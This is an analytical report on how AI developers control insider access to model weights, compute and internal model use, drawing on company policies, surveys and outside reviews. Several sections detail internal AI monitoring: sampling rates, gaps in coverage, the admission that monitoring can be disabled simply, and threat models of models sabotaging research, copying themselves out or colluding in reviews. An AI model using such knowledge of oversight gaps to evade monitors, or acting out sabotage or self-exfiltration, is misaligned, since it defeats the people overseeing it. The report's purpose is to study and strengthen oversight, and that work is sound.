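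A log entry showing that an engineer opened a session reveals little about what she did in it, and Barrett and colleagues warn that a knowledgeable insider can easily get around many tools that capture typed commands. For emergencies where nobody can predict which commands will be needed, they suggest using a restricted machine that connects only to the affected systems, perhaps without internet access, and having a colleague approve each command.

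An insider could also cause a small outage as a pretext for emergency access. Google's most critical services therefore require a second person's approval even in an emergency, and requests for sufficiently sensitive services must cite an ongoing emergency. In case the approval system itself is down, Google keeps keys offline on tamper-resistant hardware. One person can use these keys alone, and the system logs a complete transcript. At an AI developer, it could be worth splitting such a key too, so that using it takes three people, if the company can accept the time needed to reach them.

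### When the emergency route becomes the normal one

Suppose that ordinary approval takes four hours and break-glass access takes one minute. An engineer with a deadline uses the fast route for something that is not quite an emergency. She faces no consequences, so she does it again, and her colleagues start doing the same. Reviewers can look into every alarm when there are two uses a month, but at 200, somebody makes the alarm less sensitive, each review takes only a few minutes, and a malicious use looks much like all the others. Barrett and colleagues warn that audits can turn into rubber stamps and emergency access can lose its urgency in this way.

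Frequent use of emergency access also removes the pressure to fix the normal route, since the engineers best placed to complain about that route no longer have to use it. Google tries to reverse this by treating each use as a sign that a tool is missing. A team may review the week's emergency access at its weekly meeting, and if the same task keeps coming up, engineers can build a narrow tool for it. For the most critical services, there are so few grants that a security team checks every one.

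If a company cuts administrator rights too far, its staff may need emergency ("break-glass") access more often. The number of break-glass uses per month is therefore worth tracking, and a company could publish it without revealing much about its systems.

### The cloud provider's staff

Frontier developers rent much of their computing power, and their providers' engineers maintain machines that hold the developers' weights. Providers restrict these engineers' access in the ways described above. Google, for example, uses additional controls so that data centre technicians touch a machine only for a valid business reason.

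Some providers also sell customers tools to monitor or control this access. Google Cloud's Access Transparency logs what Google's staff did with a customer's content, while its Access Approval and Microsoft's Customer Lockbox let the customer refuse a request before staff get access. These products have exceptions, including some emergencies and legal demands. The provider writes the log, so the customer cannot easily tell whether it is complete. The person who approves requests for the customer is also often one of the privileged administrators whom the developer already has to worry about. Encrypting data while the chip is using it reduces the need to trust the provider's staff, but the customer then has to rely more on the chip's maker.

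The provider can also act as a check on the developer, because the developer's chief executive has no authority over the provider's staff. Amazon's S3 storage service has a compliance mode in which even the customer's most powerful account cannot delete a file before a set date. A developer that stored its logs this way would protect them from its own administrators. Closing the whole account would still destroy the logs, but people would notice. However, providers are not neutral, so a developer may hesitate to leave sensitive records with one. Google, for example, both invests in Anthropic and competes with it.

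### What Anthropic's policy says about the CEO

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, separates what Anthropic plans to do at each of several capability thresholds from what it recommends to the whole industry. At the threshold for automated research, it recommends that developers argue convincingly that even malicious insiders with the most access could not do significantly more to cause a catastrophe. This will "likely" require an internal usage policy, plus controls or monitoring strong enough to stop staff from evading it, "up to and including the company's CEO". The same words appear in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026).

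The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported the recommendation approvingly in a discussion of general security measures. That account is accurate but incomplete. The clause applies at only one threshold, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic's own column includes the plan, described earlier, to have AI search central logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, but does not mention the CEO.

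The threshold concerns AI that could replace the company's researchers, or that seems to have doubled the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which Anthropic says it has met the threshold, on the basis of what it expects from future models. By the policy's own reasoning, controls on chief executives are therefore now due across the industry. The recommendations would carry more weight if Anthropic had such a model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. In that case, Anthropic commits to delaying development until it can make a strong safety argument along these lines, though Anthropic itself judges whether it is that far ahead.

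Anthropic's risk reports are supposed to discuss, where relevant, whether the company meets the standard for each threshold. Its *Risk Report* (2026) came out in August, before the filing. The policy calls for a report every three to six months, so the next is due by February 2027. It should describe any controls that apply to the chief executive.

The policy leaves that person with considerable power. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to deploy. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. They need prior approval from both only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on competitors' models being risky too. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and if a report concerns the Responsible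 Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The policy has no matching rule for reports about the CEO, but the board receives quarterly updates on all reports.

Thezvi objects that Anthropic can change the policy whenever it likes. He also repeats Yoav Tzfati's point that, unless another body has a veto, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer can decide as they wish regardless of what is in the reports. Under version 3.4, the board must approve changes to the policy, so the CEO cannot rewrite it alone, but no regulator has to approve them.

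### Can anyone inside the company bind its leader?

People who think only outsiders can audit the auditors point out that everyone who runs an internal control works for the chief executive. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, makes part of this case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants legislation to provide for embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's. They would verify companies' safety practices and risk controls, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026). Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily.

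Employee-level access may not be enough for an auditor, since ordinary employees do not see what the chief executive asks a model. The terms of access also matter. The evaluation organisation METR examined non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information from what METR published. METR could at least disclose that redactions had been made.

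Defenders of internal controls can reply that outsiders mostly depend on insiders and records for what they learn. If one administrator can switch off the log, a chief executive needs only that person's cooperation to do it. If switching it off takes three key holders and sets off an alarm, perhaps eight people find out. If each has an independent 10% chance of telling someone, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. For 20 people it is 88%. A leader would choose loyal people, so the true figures are probably lower. A compulsory wait, such as three days before a change to the access rules takes effect, also gives everyone with approval rights time to object or resign, provided they hear about the change at once.

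The number of people involved may shrink as agents take over the running of clusters, unless the company keeps requiring human approvers.

The first argument seems right about a chief executive who is willing to override everyone openly. No internal rule can stop that, and only a party the executive cannot dismiss can still refuse. But people inside the company matter more against secret misuse, because they are the ones who would see it. A company could test its protections by having its chief executive ask for an unlogged session with a helpful-only model, without telling staff it was a test. It could then record how many people had to comply, how long it took, and whether anyone outside the company heard about it.

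## What AI companies say they do, 2023 to 2026

Developers have published enough about their own security to show which of these controls they claim to use. These documents are good evidence of what a company promised and when. They are also fair evidence that a control exists in some form, since hundreds of employees would know if it were made up. But they are poor evidence that the control works, because the company chooses what to describe and few outsiders can check. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's recent reports as a welcome aid to transparency that still relies largely on self-reporting.

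Companies also leave details out of what they publish, often for good reasons. Anthropic removes some from its public security roadmap to avoid informing attackers about its current protections, and gives the full version to the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and all full-time employees. This makes sense as a defence against outside thieves but is awkward as a defence against insiders, because the employees whom the controls restrict can read the full version. That access does at least let them notice if their leaders fall short of the roadmap.

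This section is mostly about Anthropic because it publishes far more than its competitors. This also makes its gaps easier to see, so another company's silence is not evidence that it has fewer gaps.

### RAND's five levels

Several developers measure their plans against *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues that the research organisation RAND published in May 2024. The report defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop from stealing its weights.

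| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading cyber-capable states |
| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

Some of RAND's advice matches the controls already described, such as authorising fewer people to access the weights. Since 2025, a separate group, the SL5 Task Force, has been working out what the top level would require in practice.

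The levels measure protection against theft, so a company could reach level 5 and still let any employee query a helpful-only model without logging the queries.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy recommends security roughly at level 4 for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic has since declared that threshold met, but level 4 is among the industry-wide recommendations it does not commit to following on its own.

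### Anthropic's protections for its weights

In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding list of controls it planned for more capable models. The list, preserved in Anthropic's online policy history (Anthropic, 2026), included several clearance levels for staff, research tools that give no direct access to weights, central storage for security logs, and decoys, such as fake model weights, to expose anyone who looked for them. Anthropic said many of the measures were already in place but did not specify which.

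Seven months later, the company released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than it had applied to any earlier model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new controls in the security half of these protections. One protects model weights with the two-person rule that Anthropic had proposed in 2023. Each request for access to the weights also requires a physical security key.

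Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the environments that hold its model weights, and it considered this the most unusual of its controls. Weights are very large files, so a low enough limit makes stealing them slow. At a hypothetical limit of 1 megabyte a second, copying 2 terabytes would take about 23 days, which would give the security team time to notice. The limits were still preliminary in May 2025. They do not restrict an insider who uses the model without copying the weights.

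For code repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure, Anthropic required every change to be cryptographically signed and every critical part to have a named team as its owner. It also required additional reviews "on some changes" and used Claude to help review routine changes. Partners that hosted its models had to meet equivalent standards, including code review by several people, audit logs and approval controls for model deployments.

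In the report, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, so some people or systems could evidently still get around the controls, though Anthropic did not say how many.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic named ten notable controls for protecting weights. Besides those above, they include making privileged cloud accounts authenticate again every hour and rejecting commands to sensitive systems from unapproved network locations, even if the credentials are valid. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the next report, lists the same ten. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them without identifying which six, so the public cannot tell whether the two-person rule has known weaknesses.

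### Which insiders the standard covers

Anthropic distinguishes basic from sophisticated insiders by their access, not their skill. A sophisticated insider has standing access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access to them. All other insiders are basic, even if they are expert hackers.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers only basic insiders. The company's policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" by name until 14 May 2025, when Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and anyone compromised by a state. It activated ASL-3 later that month. The change was substantial for insider misuse, although Anthropic called it a minor revision, because people with a reason to work with a model's weights are the best placed to misuse them.

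Under this definition, anyone who can request access to weights through the two-person rule is a sophisticated insider and therefore outside the standard's scope. The rule still hinders such a person, because a colleague must approve the request, but Anthropic does not claim that its protections as a whole would stop them. Read literally, the definition may also put some cloud providers' staff outside the scope, since they maintain machines that the weights run on.

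When Anthropic announced ASL-3, it promised to keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it still excluded them from the standard's scope, and said that covering them would take security investments beyond what it had achieved. According to rud.is, the August report excludes them again and adds that no frontier developer currently meets the standard needed to cover them.

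Openly excluding these insiders is better than promising a protection that does not exist. GovAI similarly argues, about the 2026 policy as a whole, that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company would not follow in practice. Still, "ASL-3" does not mean protection against Anthropic's own researchers.

### Fewer standing permissions in 2026

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on 31 August, describes a company-wide security effort that began in early April. Mythos had made Anthropic a more attractive target, and the company's older access controls no longer suited its use of autonomous agents. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

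Anthropic says it has already reduced the number of accounts, human and automated, with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data. It says it has also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and made internal services verify one another's identity before communicating. The post doesn't give the number of accounts before or after, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

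Removing standing access means that sophisticated insiders have to request it, which involves a second person and leaves a record. They still count as sophisticated rather than basic insiders if they can make that request.

### How much staff use Anthropic monitors

Controls on staff matter most for models that customers never receive. In August 2026, Anthropic had no plan to release an internal model it called Model 2, which appeared to be stronger than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Safeguards built into a public product don't protect against staff misusing such a model.

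Anthropic has said more about monitoring its employees' use of coding agents than about monitoring their other uses of models. In February 2026, an AI monitor checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, produced for more than 90% of employees. Some employees had opted out, for example because they worked with user data that needed stronger privacy protection than the monitor could offer. The monitor raised about 10,000 flags a week. Other models filtered and summarised them, and a researcher read about 20 of the transcripts.

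In tests, the supervisor caught 91% of 187 synthetic attacks and all five attacks that staff had edited into real transcripts. Those attacks imitated a model working against the company. Transcripts of an employee giving an obedient model a harmful task might look quite different, and the reported tests do not measure how well the supervisor would catch them.

By August, Anthropic ran two monitors at different rates for different kinds of traffic. One reads only the model's output, and the other also reads the prompt. rud.is reproduces the rates. The last column below is calculated from them and assumes that the monitors sample requests independently.

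| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked | Chance of checking at least one of 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answers from common agent software | Output | 100% | 100% |
| Other reasoning and answers that involve tools | Output | 5% | 99% |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% | Over 99.9% |
| Other programmatic traffic that involves tools | Prompt and output | 0.2% | 18% |
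| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently | 2% |

The rates are highest where an agent can take actions, which makes sense if the main worry is a misbehaving agent. An employee who types questions about a pathogen into a plain chat window would presumably fall in the last row. If she asked a hundred questions, there would be about a 2% chance that this monitor would check any of them.

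Anthropic has other systems that might catch an employee who misuses its models. In February, it said that it also screened internal traffic for specific kinds of misuse, including bioweapons development, and that this screening was heavy but not universal. The company described the screening in only half a sentence, although it is the control most directly aimed at what staff ask the models to do. Its security team separately monitors actions on servers and laptops, partly to find malicious insiders.

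Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring does not cover all agent use and can be disabled in simple ways. It explains these weaknesses only in the unredacted version of its August report. For a similar report on Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic let its technical employees read the text it had redacted. If it did the same in August, the employees most able to disable the monitoring could read about ways to do so.

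Some of these rates are probably out of date, because Anthropic said in its 31 August post that it had extended monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use. It also said it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Controls that prevent mistakes may still be easy for a determined person to turn off.

### "Eyes on everything"

Anthropic aims by 1 January 2027 to keep central records of its critical AI development and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. The company calls this moving towards an "eyes on everything" state. Its stated reasons include preventing theft and sabotage, and making sure that no insider, outside attacker or model has manipulated the training of its models.

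Anthropic's documents differ in how firmly they state this aim. The Responsible Scaling Policy says that Anthropic "will" achieve this state and maintain the logs, but a footnote explains that this part of the policy only summarises commitments made elsewhere. The policy describes roadmap goals as public targets, not hard commitments, and Anthropic grades its own progress.

Anthropic's record on earlier targets is mixed. By October 2026 it had finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards ahead of schedule, but it had moved one security deadline from May to September and retired a goal on alignment. The wording and date of the goal for central records have not changed since at least the version of the roadmap published in May.

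The due date for the records now looks late by Anthropic's own reasoning. In the roadmap, the company expected to have most of its goals in place by the time AI could automate or dramatically accelerate research, which it thought plausible as soon as early 2027. On 10 November 2026, about seven weeks before the records are due, it declared that this threshold had been met.

The goal does not define "critical development activity", and how much the plan would do about misuse depends on that definition. Training runs and changes to safety filters surely count. But an employee who asks a helpful-only model how to attack a power grid is not developing AI, so a system that fully met the goal might have no record of the conversation. If Anthropic wants its records to cover insiders' misuse as well as sabotage, it will have to include ordinary use of its models.

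### A trial of isolated environments

In one of its "moonshot" security projects, Anthropic also explored what its main workflows would look like under extreme security, including air-gapped operation, in which computers have no connection to outside networks. In May 2026, Anthropic said initial discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, and it postponed the first phase so that staff could work on more ordinary improvements.

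On 19 October, Anthropic reported that it had broadly achieved the substance of the first phase. Staff had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, examined the systems that would take longest to change, and listed the controls that isolation would need. Anthropic has begun putting those controls into production and plans to run some inference systems in isolated environments soon. It gave physical security less attention, choosing to prioritize other work.

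The update does not include how much the controls reduce productivity, which other developers would most like to know. A company in a close race might accept a 5% loss but almost certainly not a 50% loss. Publishing a rough figure would reveal little to an attacker, and it would help settle whether strict controls slow research too much, which is the usual objection to them.

Isolation would make it harder for a researcher to take weights out of the environment or use a tool that keeps no logs, but she could still misuse a model inside the environment. Anthropic's second moonshot, which checks that outputs come from the intended weights, addresses tampering but not harmful requests.

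### OpenAI

OpenAI's fullest public account of staff access is *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*, a post from June 2024. It describes an internal service called AccessManager, which sends employees' access requests to the approvers specified by policy. More than one person must approve access to storage that holds sensitive research weights, and grants can expire automatically. One of OpenAI's models suggests specific roles to the employee, so that fewer people get broad permissions they do not need.

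OpenAI similarly requires more than one person to approve a change before it joins the code deployed to its infrastructure. This is close to a two-person rule for deployments, but the post is about the research environment, and the rule may not extend to the system prompts and filters that shape ChatGPT's answers.

OpenAI described these controls as in use. But the post is now two and a half years old, and OpenAI has since grown greatly and begun relying on agents for much of its coding.

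OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company rewrote in April 2025, is mainly about dangerous capabilities. A model that reaches the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The framework also covers some agents that OpenAI deploys only internally, if they represent a substantial advance. It calls for security controls based on least privilege, but it is not a usage policy for staff and does not specify which questions they may not ask a model.

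In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some internal Astra work. The pause applied to projects rather than to individual staff. In its statements, OpenAI did not specify who within an approved project may use the model or what it records about those users.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set out levels of protection for model weights and addressed insider access unusually directly. At one of the middle levels, nobody outside the core research team would be able to access a model's raw weights alone, unless the company granted an exception for business need. At the top level, nobody at all would have access alone, and only approved, digitally signed programs could use the weights. The framework was describing possible future measures, not Google's practice at the time.

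Later versions replaced the earlier scale with RAND's levels. Version 3, published in September 2025 and since revised as version 3.1, recommends roughly level 3 for a model that could greatly accelerate AI research, and level 4 for one that could automate it. Because RAND's level 3 covers insiders, this recommendation is stricter as written than ASL-3. But the recommendations are for the whole field, and Google DeepMind says its own adoption may depend on what other developers do.

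The newer framework is also less specific. "Roughly level 3" gives a company considerable freedom in choosing controls, whereas an auditor could quickly test compliance with "no unilateral access".

Version 3 extended the company's safety reviews, which had focused on external launches, to large internal deployments of models that are advanced at AI research. The reviews assess whether a model is safe to use at scale, not whether a particular employee is using it properly.

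For deployments, the best evidence is still the two-person code review that Google applies to most of its production software.

### xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Chinese developers

xAI's clearest promise about insiders came after somebody changed Grok's system prompt in May 2025. The company said that the change had circumvented its existing review process, and promised additional checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review. In effect, this is a two-person rule for one kind of deployment change. Its Risk Management Framework, from August 2025, sets a different aim for security, which is to keep a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models.

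Meta is one of the few companies to say that it would let fewer staff use a dangerous model. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier AI Framework, Meta would limit access to a core research team if it rated a model as high risk. If it rated a model as critical risk, it would stop development and limit access to a small number of experts. The plan restricts access effectively but doesn't cover oversight of the experts who keep it, which is the weakness that Forethought warned of.

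Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, also from February 2025, promises that security for high-risk models will protect against most cybercrime groups and insider threats. One example it gives is letting only core researchers and safety and security staff access the most capable models' weights. Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, published the same month, commits the company not to deploy a model that crosses a critical threshold unless adequate safeguards are in place. It supports this commitment mainly by describing the security of Amazon's cloud services.

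Leading Chinese developers appear to publish much less about controls on their own staff. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed general AI safety commitments that cover testing and infrastructure security. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a detailed risk management framework, but it is more a proposal for the field than an account of what any company does.

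Many Chinese developers also release their weights for anyone to download. After a release, an employee gains little by stealing them, and outsiders can remove the model's refusals as easily as insiders can. Access controls still matter before the release, and for any stronger model the company keeps to itself. They also matter for the live service, because someone who edits its system prompt could harm users.

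### Much about weights, little about queries

Most of the controls that companies disclose protect model weights, for understandable reasons. Weights are files in known places, so a company can count the people who have access and require a second person's approval. Outsiders also want to steal them. Harmful queries are harder to control because they look much like the legitimate ones around them. Companies may also be reluctant to publish rules about watching their own employees.

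These protections still address theft more than use. Someone with permission to use a helpful-only model does not need to steal it, and securing the model file does not restrict what that person asks it.

| Company | Restricted model access | Two people for weights | Two people for compute jobs | Two people for deployments | Logging of staff queries | Retention of staff logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
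| Anthropic | In place: roles and least privilege | In place since 2025 | Not stated | Partly: extra reviews on some code changes | Partial monitoring; central development records planned for January 2027 | Not stated |
| OpenAI | In place: roles and expiring grants (2024) | In place (2024) | Not stated | In place for research infrastructure (2024) | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | Recommended: security rises with capability | Proposed in 2024 | Not stated | In place for most Google production code | Not stated | Not stated |
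| xAI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Promised for system prompts (2025) | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta | Planned for high-risk models (2025) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Access to weights limited by role (2025) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

*"Not stated" refers to the documents discussed in this section. The table omits Amazon and the Chinese developers, whose documents are too general to compare on these points.*

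## What surveys and outside reviewers found

None of the company documents specifies how long the company keeps logs of staff queries. Surveys can help to fill such gaps because every company gets the same questions. The main survey is part of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades leading developers on safety. The institute, a non-profit, sent 34 questions to eight companies on 13 October 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai responded, but Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not.

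### Five boxes about internal use

Question 25 asked which safeguards a company requires for "broad internal deployments", meaning that many teams have a model for normal use. A company could tick any of these:

- protections against misuse, including cyber and biological risks, that work while the model is running;
- restricted access to helpful-only models, with time-limited grants for staff who apply with a legitimate research need;
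- logs of all internal inputs and outputs, kept for at least 30 days;
- analysis of all internal interactions for abnormal activity, including harmful use;
- live monitoring that automatically edits or regenerates suspicious outputs.

It could also answer that it had only a written plan to start logging, that it required none of these, or "other".

Two of the eight companies ticked boxes. xAI ticked the misuse protections and the restriction on helpful-only models. Z.ai ticked that restriction and the 30-day logs, and was the only company to say that it kept full logs for a month. Anthropic wrote that it had a "nuanced rigorous approach" that varied with the product, the type of harm and the use. OpenAI referred to its previous answer, which cited its framework's rules for "Critical" models and said that it had no such models. Google DeepMind left the question blank.

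The Future of Life Institute asked the same question for the July 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index* and again for the July 2026 edition.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | All five safeguards | Helpful-only restriction, logs | All except the helpful-only restriction |
| xAI | Logs | Misuse protections, helpful-only restriction | No response to survey |
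| OpenAI | Referred to another answer | Referred to another answer | Referred to another answer |
| Anthropic | No response to survey | "Nuanced rigorous approach" | "Nuanced rigorous approach" |
| Google DeepMind | No response to survey | Left blank | Left blank |
| Meta | No response to survey | No response to survey | Left blank |
| DeepSeek | No response to survey | No response to survey | No response to survey |
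| Alibaba Cloud | Not surveyed | No response to survey | No response to survey |
| Mistral | Not surveyed | Not surveyed | No response to survey |

xAI's two sets of answers have nothing in common. In July 2025 it said that it logged everything, and a few months later it left that box empty and ticked two others. Z.ai went from five boxes to two and then to four. Perhaps both companies changed their practices that quickly, but it seems at least as likely that different employees filled in the form or read it differently. The published answers do not explain the changes.

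OpenAI's 2026 answer still refers readers to question 24, but the questions had been renumbered and question 24 is now about when outside safety tests took place (OpenAI said they finished after broad internal deployment). OpenAI presumably meant question 25, where its answer is much more informative than before. It says an AI monitor now reviews full conversations, including the model's reasoning, in all standard internal deployments of its coding agents. The monitor alerts the company when an agent may be acting against the user's intent or breaking internal security and compliance policies.

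The second kind of alert might expose an employee who uses an agent to break the rules. But OpenAI says internal deployment deserves attention "not because of misuse", but because a model with strong hacking skills might copy itself out of the company or sabotage research. The answer covers coding agents and does not mention ordinary chat sessions.

### What the answers leave out

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It publishes grades that depend partly on whether a company answers its survey, so companies have a reason to respond and to make their controls look good. Cautious answers, however, can understate a company's controls. A company that logs 99% of its internal use cannot honestly tick a box that says "all", so it would look the same in the results as one that logs nothing.

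The wording also misses much of the use that matters most here. The survey distinguishes broad deployment from "development access", which is limited to teams testing or developing a model. Helpful-only models will often fall under development access, so a company could answer question 25 accurately without covering them. None of the boxes mentions executives, exceptions, large compute jobs or who can edit the logs.

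Outside evaluators sometimes get less restricted models than customers do. OpenAI said in 2026 that it had given evaluators a helpful-only or base model (one without the later training in how to behave). It also offers not to retain their data where technically feasible. Google DeepMind said that it neither logs nor keeps evaluators' inputs and outputs before release, although some evaluators agree to share them. This protects evaluators' test questions and independence, but it also means that some people with authorised access to unreleased models leave no transcript. A company could get most of the benefits of both confidentiality and logging by having a third party hold encrypted transcripts, to be opened only in an investigation.

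### METR's review of Anthropic's safeguards

A reviewer with access to confidential material can ask follow-up questions, as METR did in early 2026. Anthropic had argued in a published report that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, partly because of the company's security and monitoring. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal critique, and asked the company more than two dozen questions.

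METR agreed that the risk from the model's own misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but found significant problems in the analysis behind three of the four main claims. One of the three was that the model's limited abilities and the safeguards together made ambitious harm very difficult, which METR accepted anyway. It also said it would have been less confident in its overall conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is evidence about the model's behaviour, but it does little to show whether the safeguards would stop a person.

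Several of METR's recommendations would also help guard against misconduct by staff. METR wanted Anthropic to extend the monitoring of its coding agent from about 10% of activity to nearly all of it, which Anthropic had partly done by August. It also recommended test attacks on the company's review processes, including that monitoring and the review of code changes, to find out what they miss. METR did not run such attacks, but if Anthropic does, it could include a case in which an employee tries to get a harmful change approved. For important reviews, METR advised using several AI models and having people check the results, so that one model's mistake or collusion would matter less.

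METR discussed staff controls only briefly. Anthropic had argued that it protected its weights from some insiders, and that without further safeguards it would not give the model more permissions than a single insider has. METR replied that a model used throughout the company probably has more ways to gain extra permissions than any one employee. It dropped this objection after Anthropic revised its report. METR took the protections against insiders as given, so its broad agreement with Anthropic is not an endorsement of them.

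Anthropic surveyed 16 employees about whether the model could become a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after the company followed up with them, and Anthropic's report said that none of the 16 believed the model could become such a replacement in that time. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. Employees could feel the same pressure if their company asked whether managers follow the access rules.

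The terms of the review also let Anthropic require redactions or veto publication, although METR could tell people that a review was under way. METR rephrased one minor point, and it says that none of its main conclusions depended on what it removed. It wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a general veto.

### Do cloud providers' staff count as insiders?

In late 2025, an outside critic, Habryka (2025), argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Anthropic was probably breaking the promise in its ASL-3 security standard to protect model weights strongly against most attempts to steal them. By Habryka's account, the standard covers attacks by corporate espionage teams, and Anthropic's models ran in many data centres belonging to Amazon and Google, with Microsoft having just become a third host. A senior executive at one of these companies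 could order such a team to take the weights. The team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines, and Habryka thought a competent one could then extract the weights without much difficulty.

Habryka objected that Anthropic's policy promised something the company was not doing. He did not call Anthropic's choice reckless, and he thought the theft unlikely, putting the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year at about 6%.

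Two Anthropic employees replied. Jason Clinton, the deputy head of information security, wrote that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions, but that he could not discuss particular partnerships. Holden Karnofsky wrote that the scenario was outside the policy's scope because the May 2025 revision had excluded sophisticated insiders. He thought it natural to count people with authorised access at a provider as insiders, since they are hard to defend against for the same reasons as Anthropic's own employees. His main concern at this level of capability was terrorists acting alone or in small groups, not large technology companies.

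Habryka answered that everyone he had asked, between five and 15 people, took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. On that reading, he expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people, whereas Karnofsky's seemed to cover 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the providers had authorised access to weights. He later said he had been thinking of people authorised to access the weights themselves, and did not know why the policy referred to "systems that process model weights" instead. Under this narrower reading, most of the providers' staff were back within the standard's scope.

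| Who counts as a sophisticated insider | Consequence for the promise |
|---|---|
| Only Anthropic's own people with access to the relevant systems | Anthropic must be able to stop a provider's espionage team |
| Anyone, at any company, with access to systems that process weights | No breach, but many people at other companies fall outside the standard |
| Anyone, at any company, with authorised access to the weights | Anthropic must be able to stop the provider's other staff, so compliance depends on how hard the theft would be |

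Habryka has the stronger argument about wording. The policy lists "internal employees" and "corporate espionage teams" as separate kinds of attacker, and a reader would be unlikely to guess that the second excludes the companies with the easiest access. The technical premise is less certain. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that no employee can read customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in that design. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited physical access have a long record of defeating such protections. Karnofsky guessed that theft would be quite difficult for provider staff without authorised access to the weights, but he was not confident.

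Karnofsky agreed to argue for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. The wording matters for misuse as well as theft, because anyone who can access the weights may also be able to bypass Anthropic's logs.

### How much outsiders can see

The Future of Life Institute also grades companies on whether they have plans to monitor and control models in internal use. In December 2025, it found no public plan from seven of the eight companies and only an early sketch from Google DeepMind. By July 2026, it had found a public plan from OpenAI and relevant commitments from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but no public plan from the other five companies. OpenAI's framework suggests recording every agent action in a database that nobody can edit, though only as an illustration of possible safeguards. Outsiders can now see more of what companies plan, but the indicator covers models that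 pursue their own goals, not staff.

Under another of the institute's indicators, which is closer to Forethought's concern, companies should have reliable protocols to stop insiders from using superintelligent systems to seize political power. The December 2025 entries for the eight companies describe no such protocol. The best grade in the wider category, which also covers monitoring and safety research, was a D in December 2025 and a D+ in July 2026.

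Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommended that OpenAI end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews risks. They could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

Governments may also know little about how AI companies use their models internally. In *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Hashim quotes the policy commentator Dave Kasten on a US executive order that introduced a 30-day review period. Kasten called the period a reasonable compromise but thought that how much the government learns about internal deployments was more important. He noted that Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for about a month before the US government knew about it.

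### Where the evidence agrees and where it clashes

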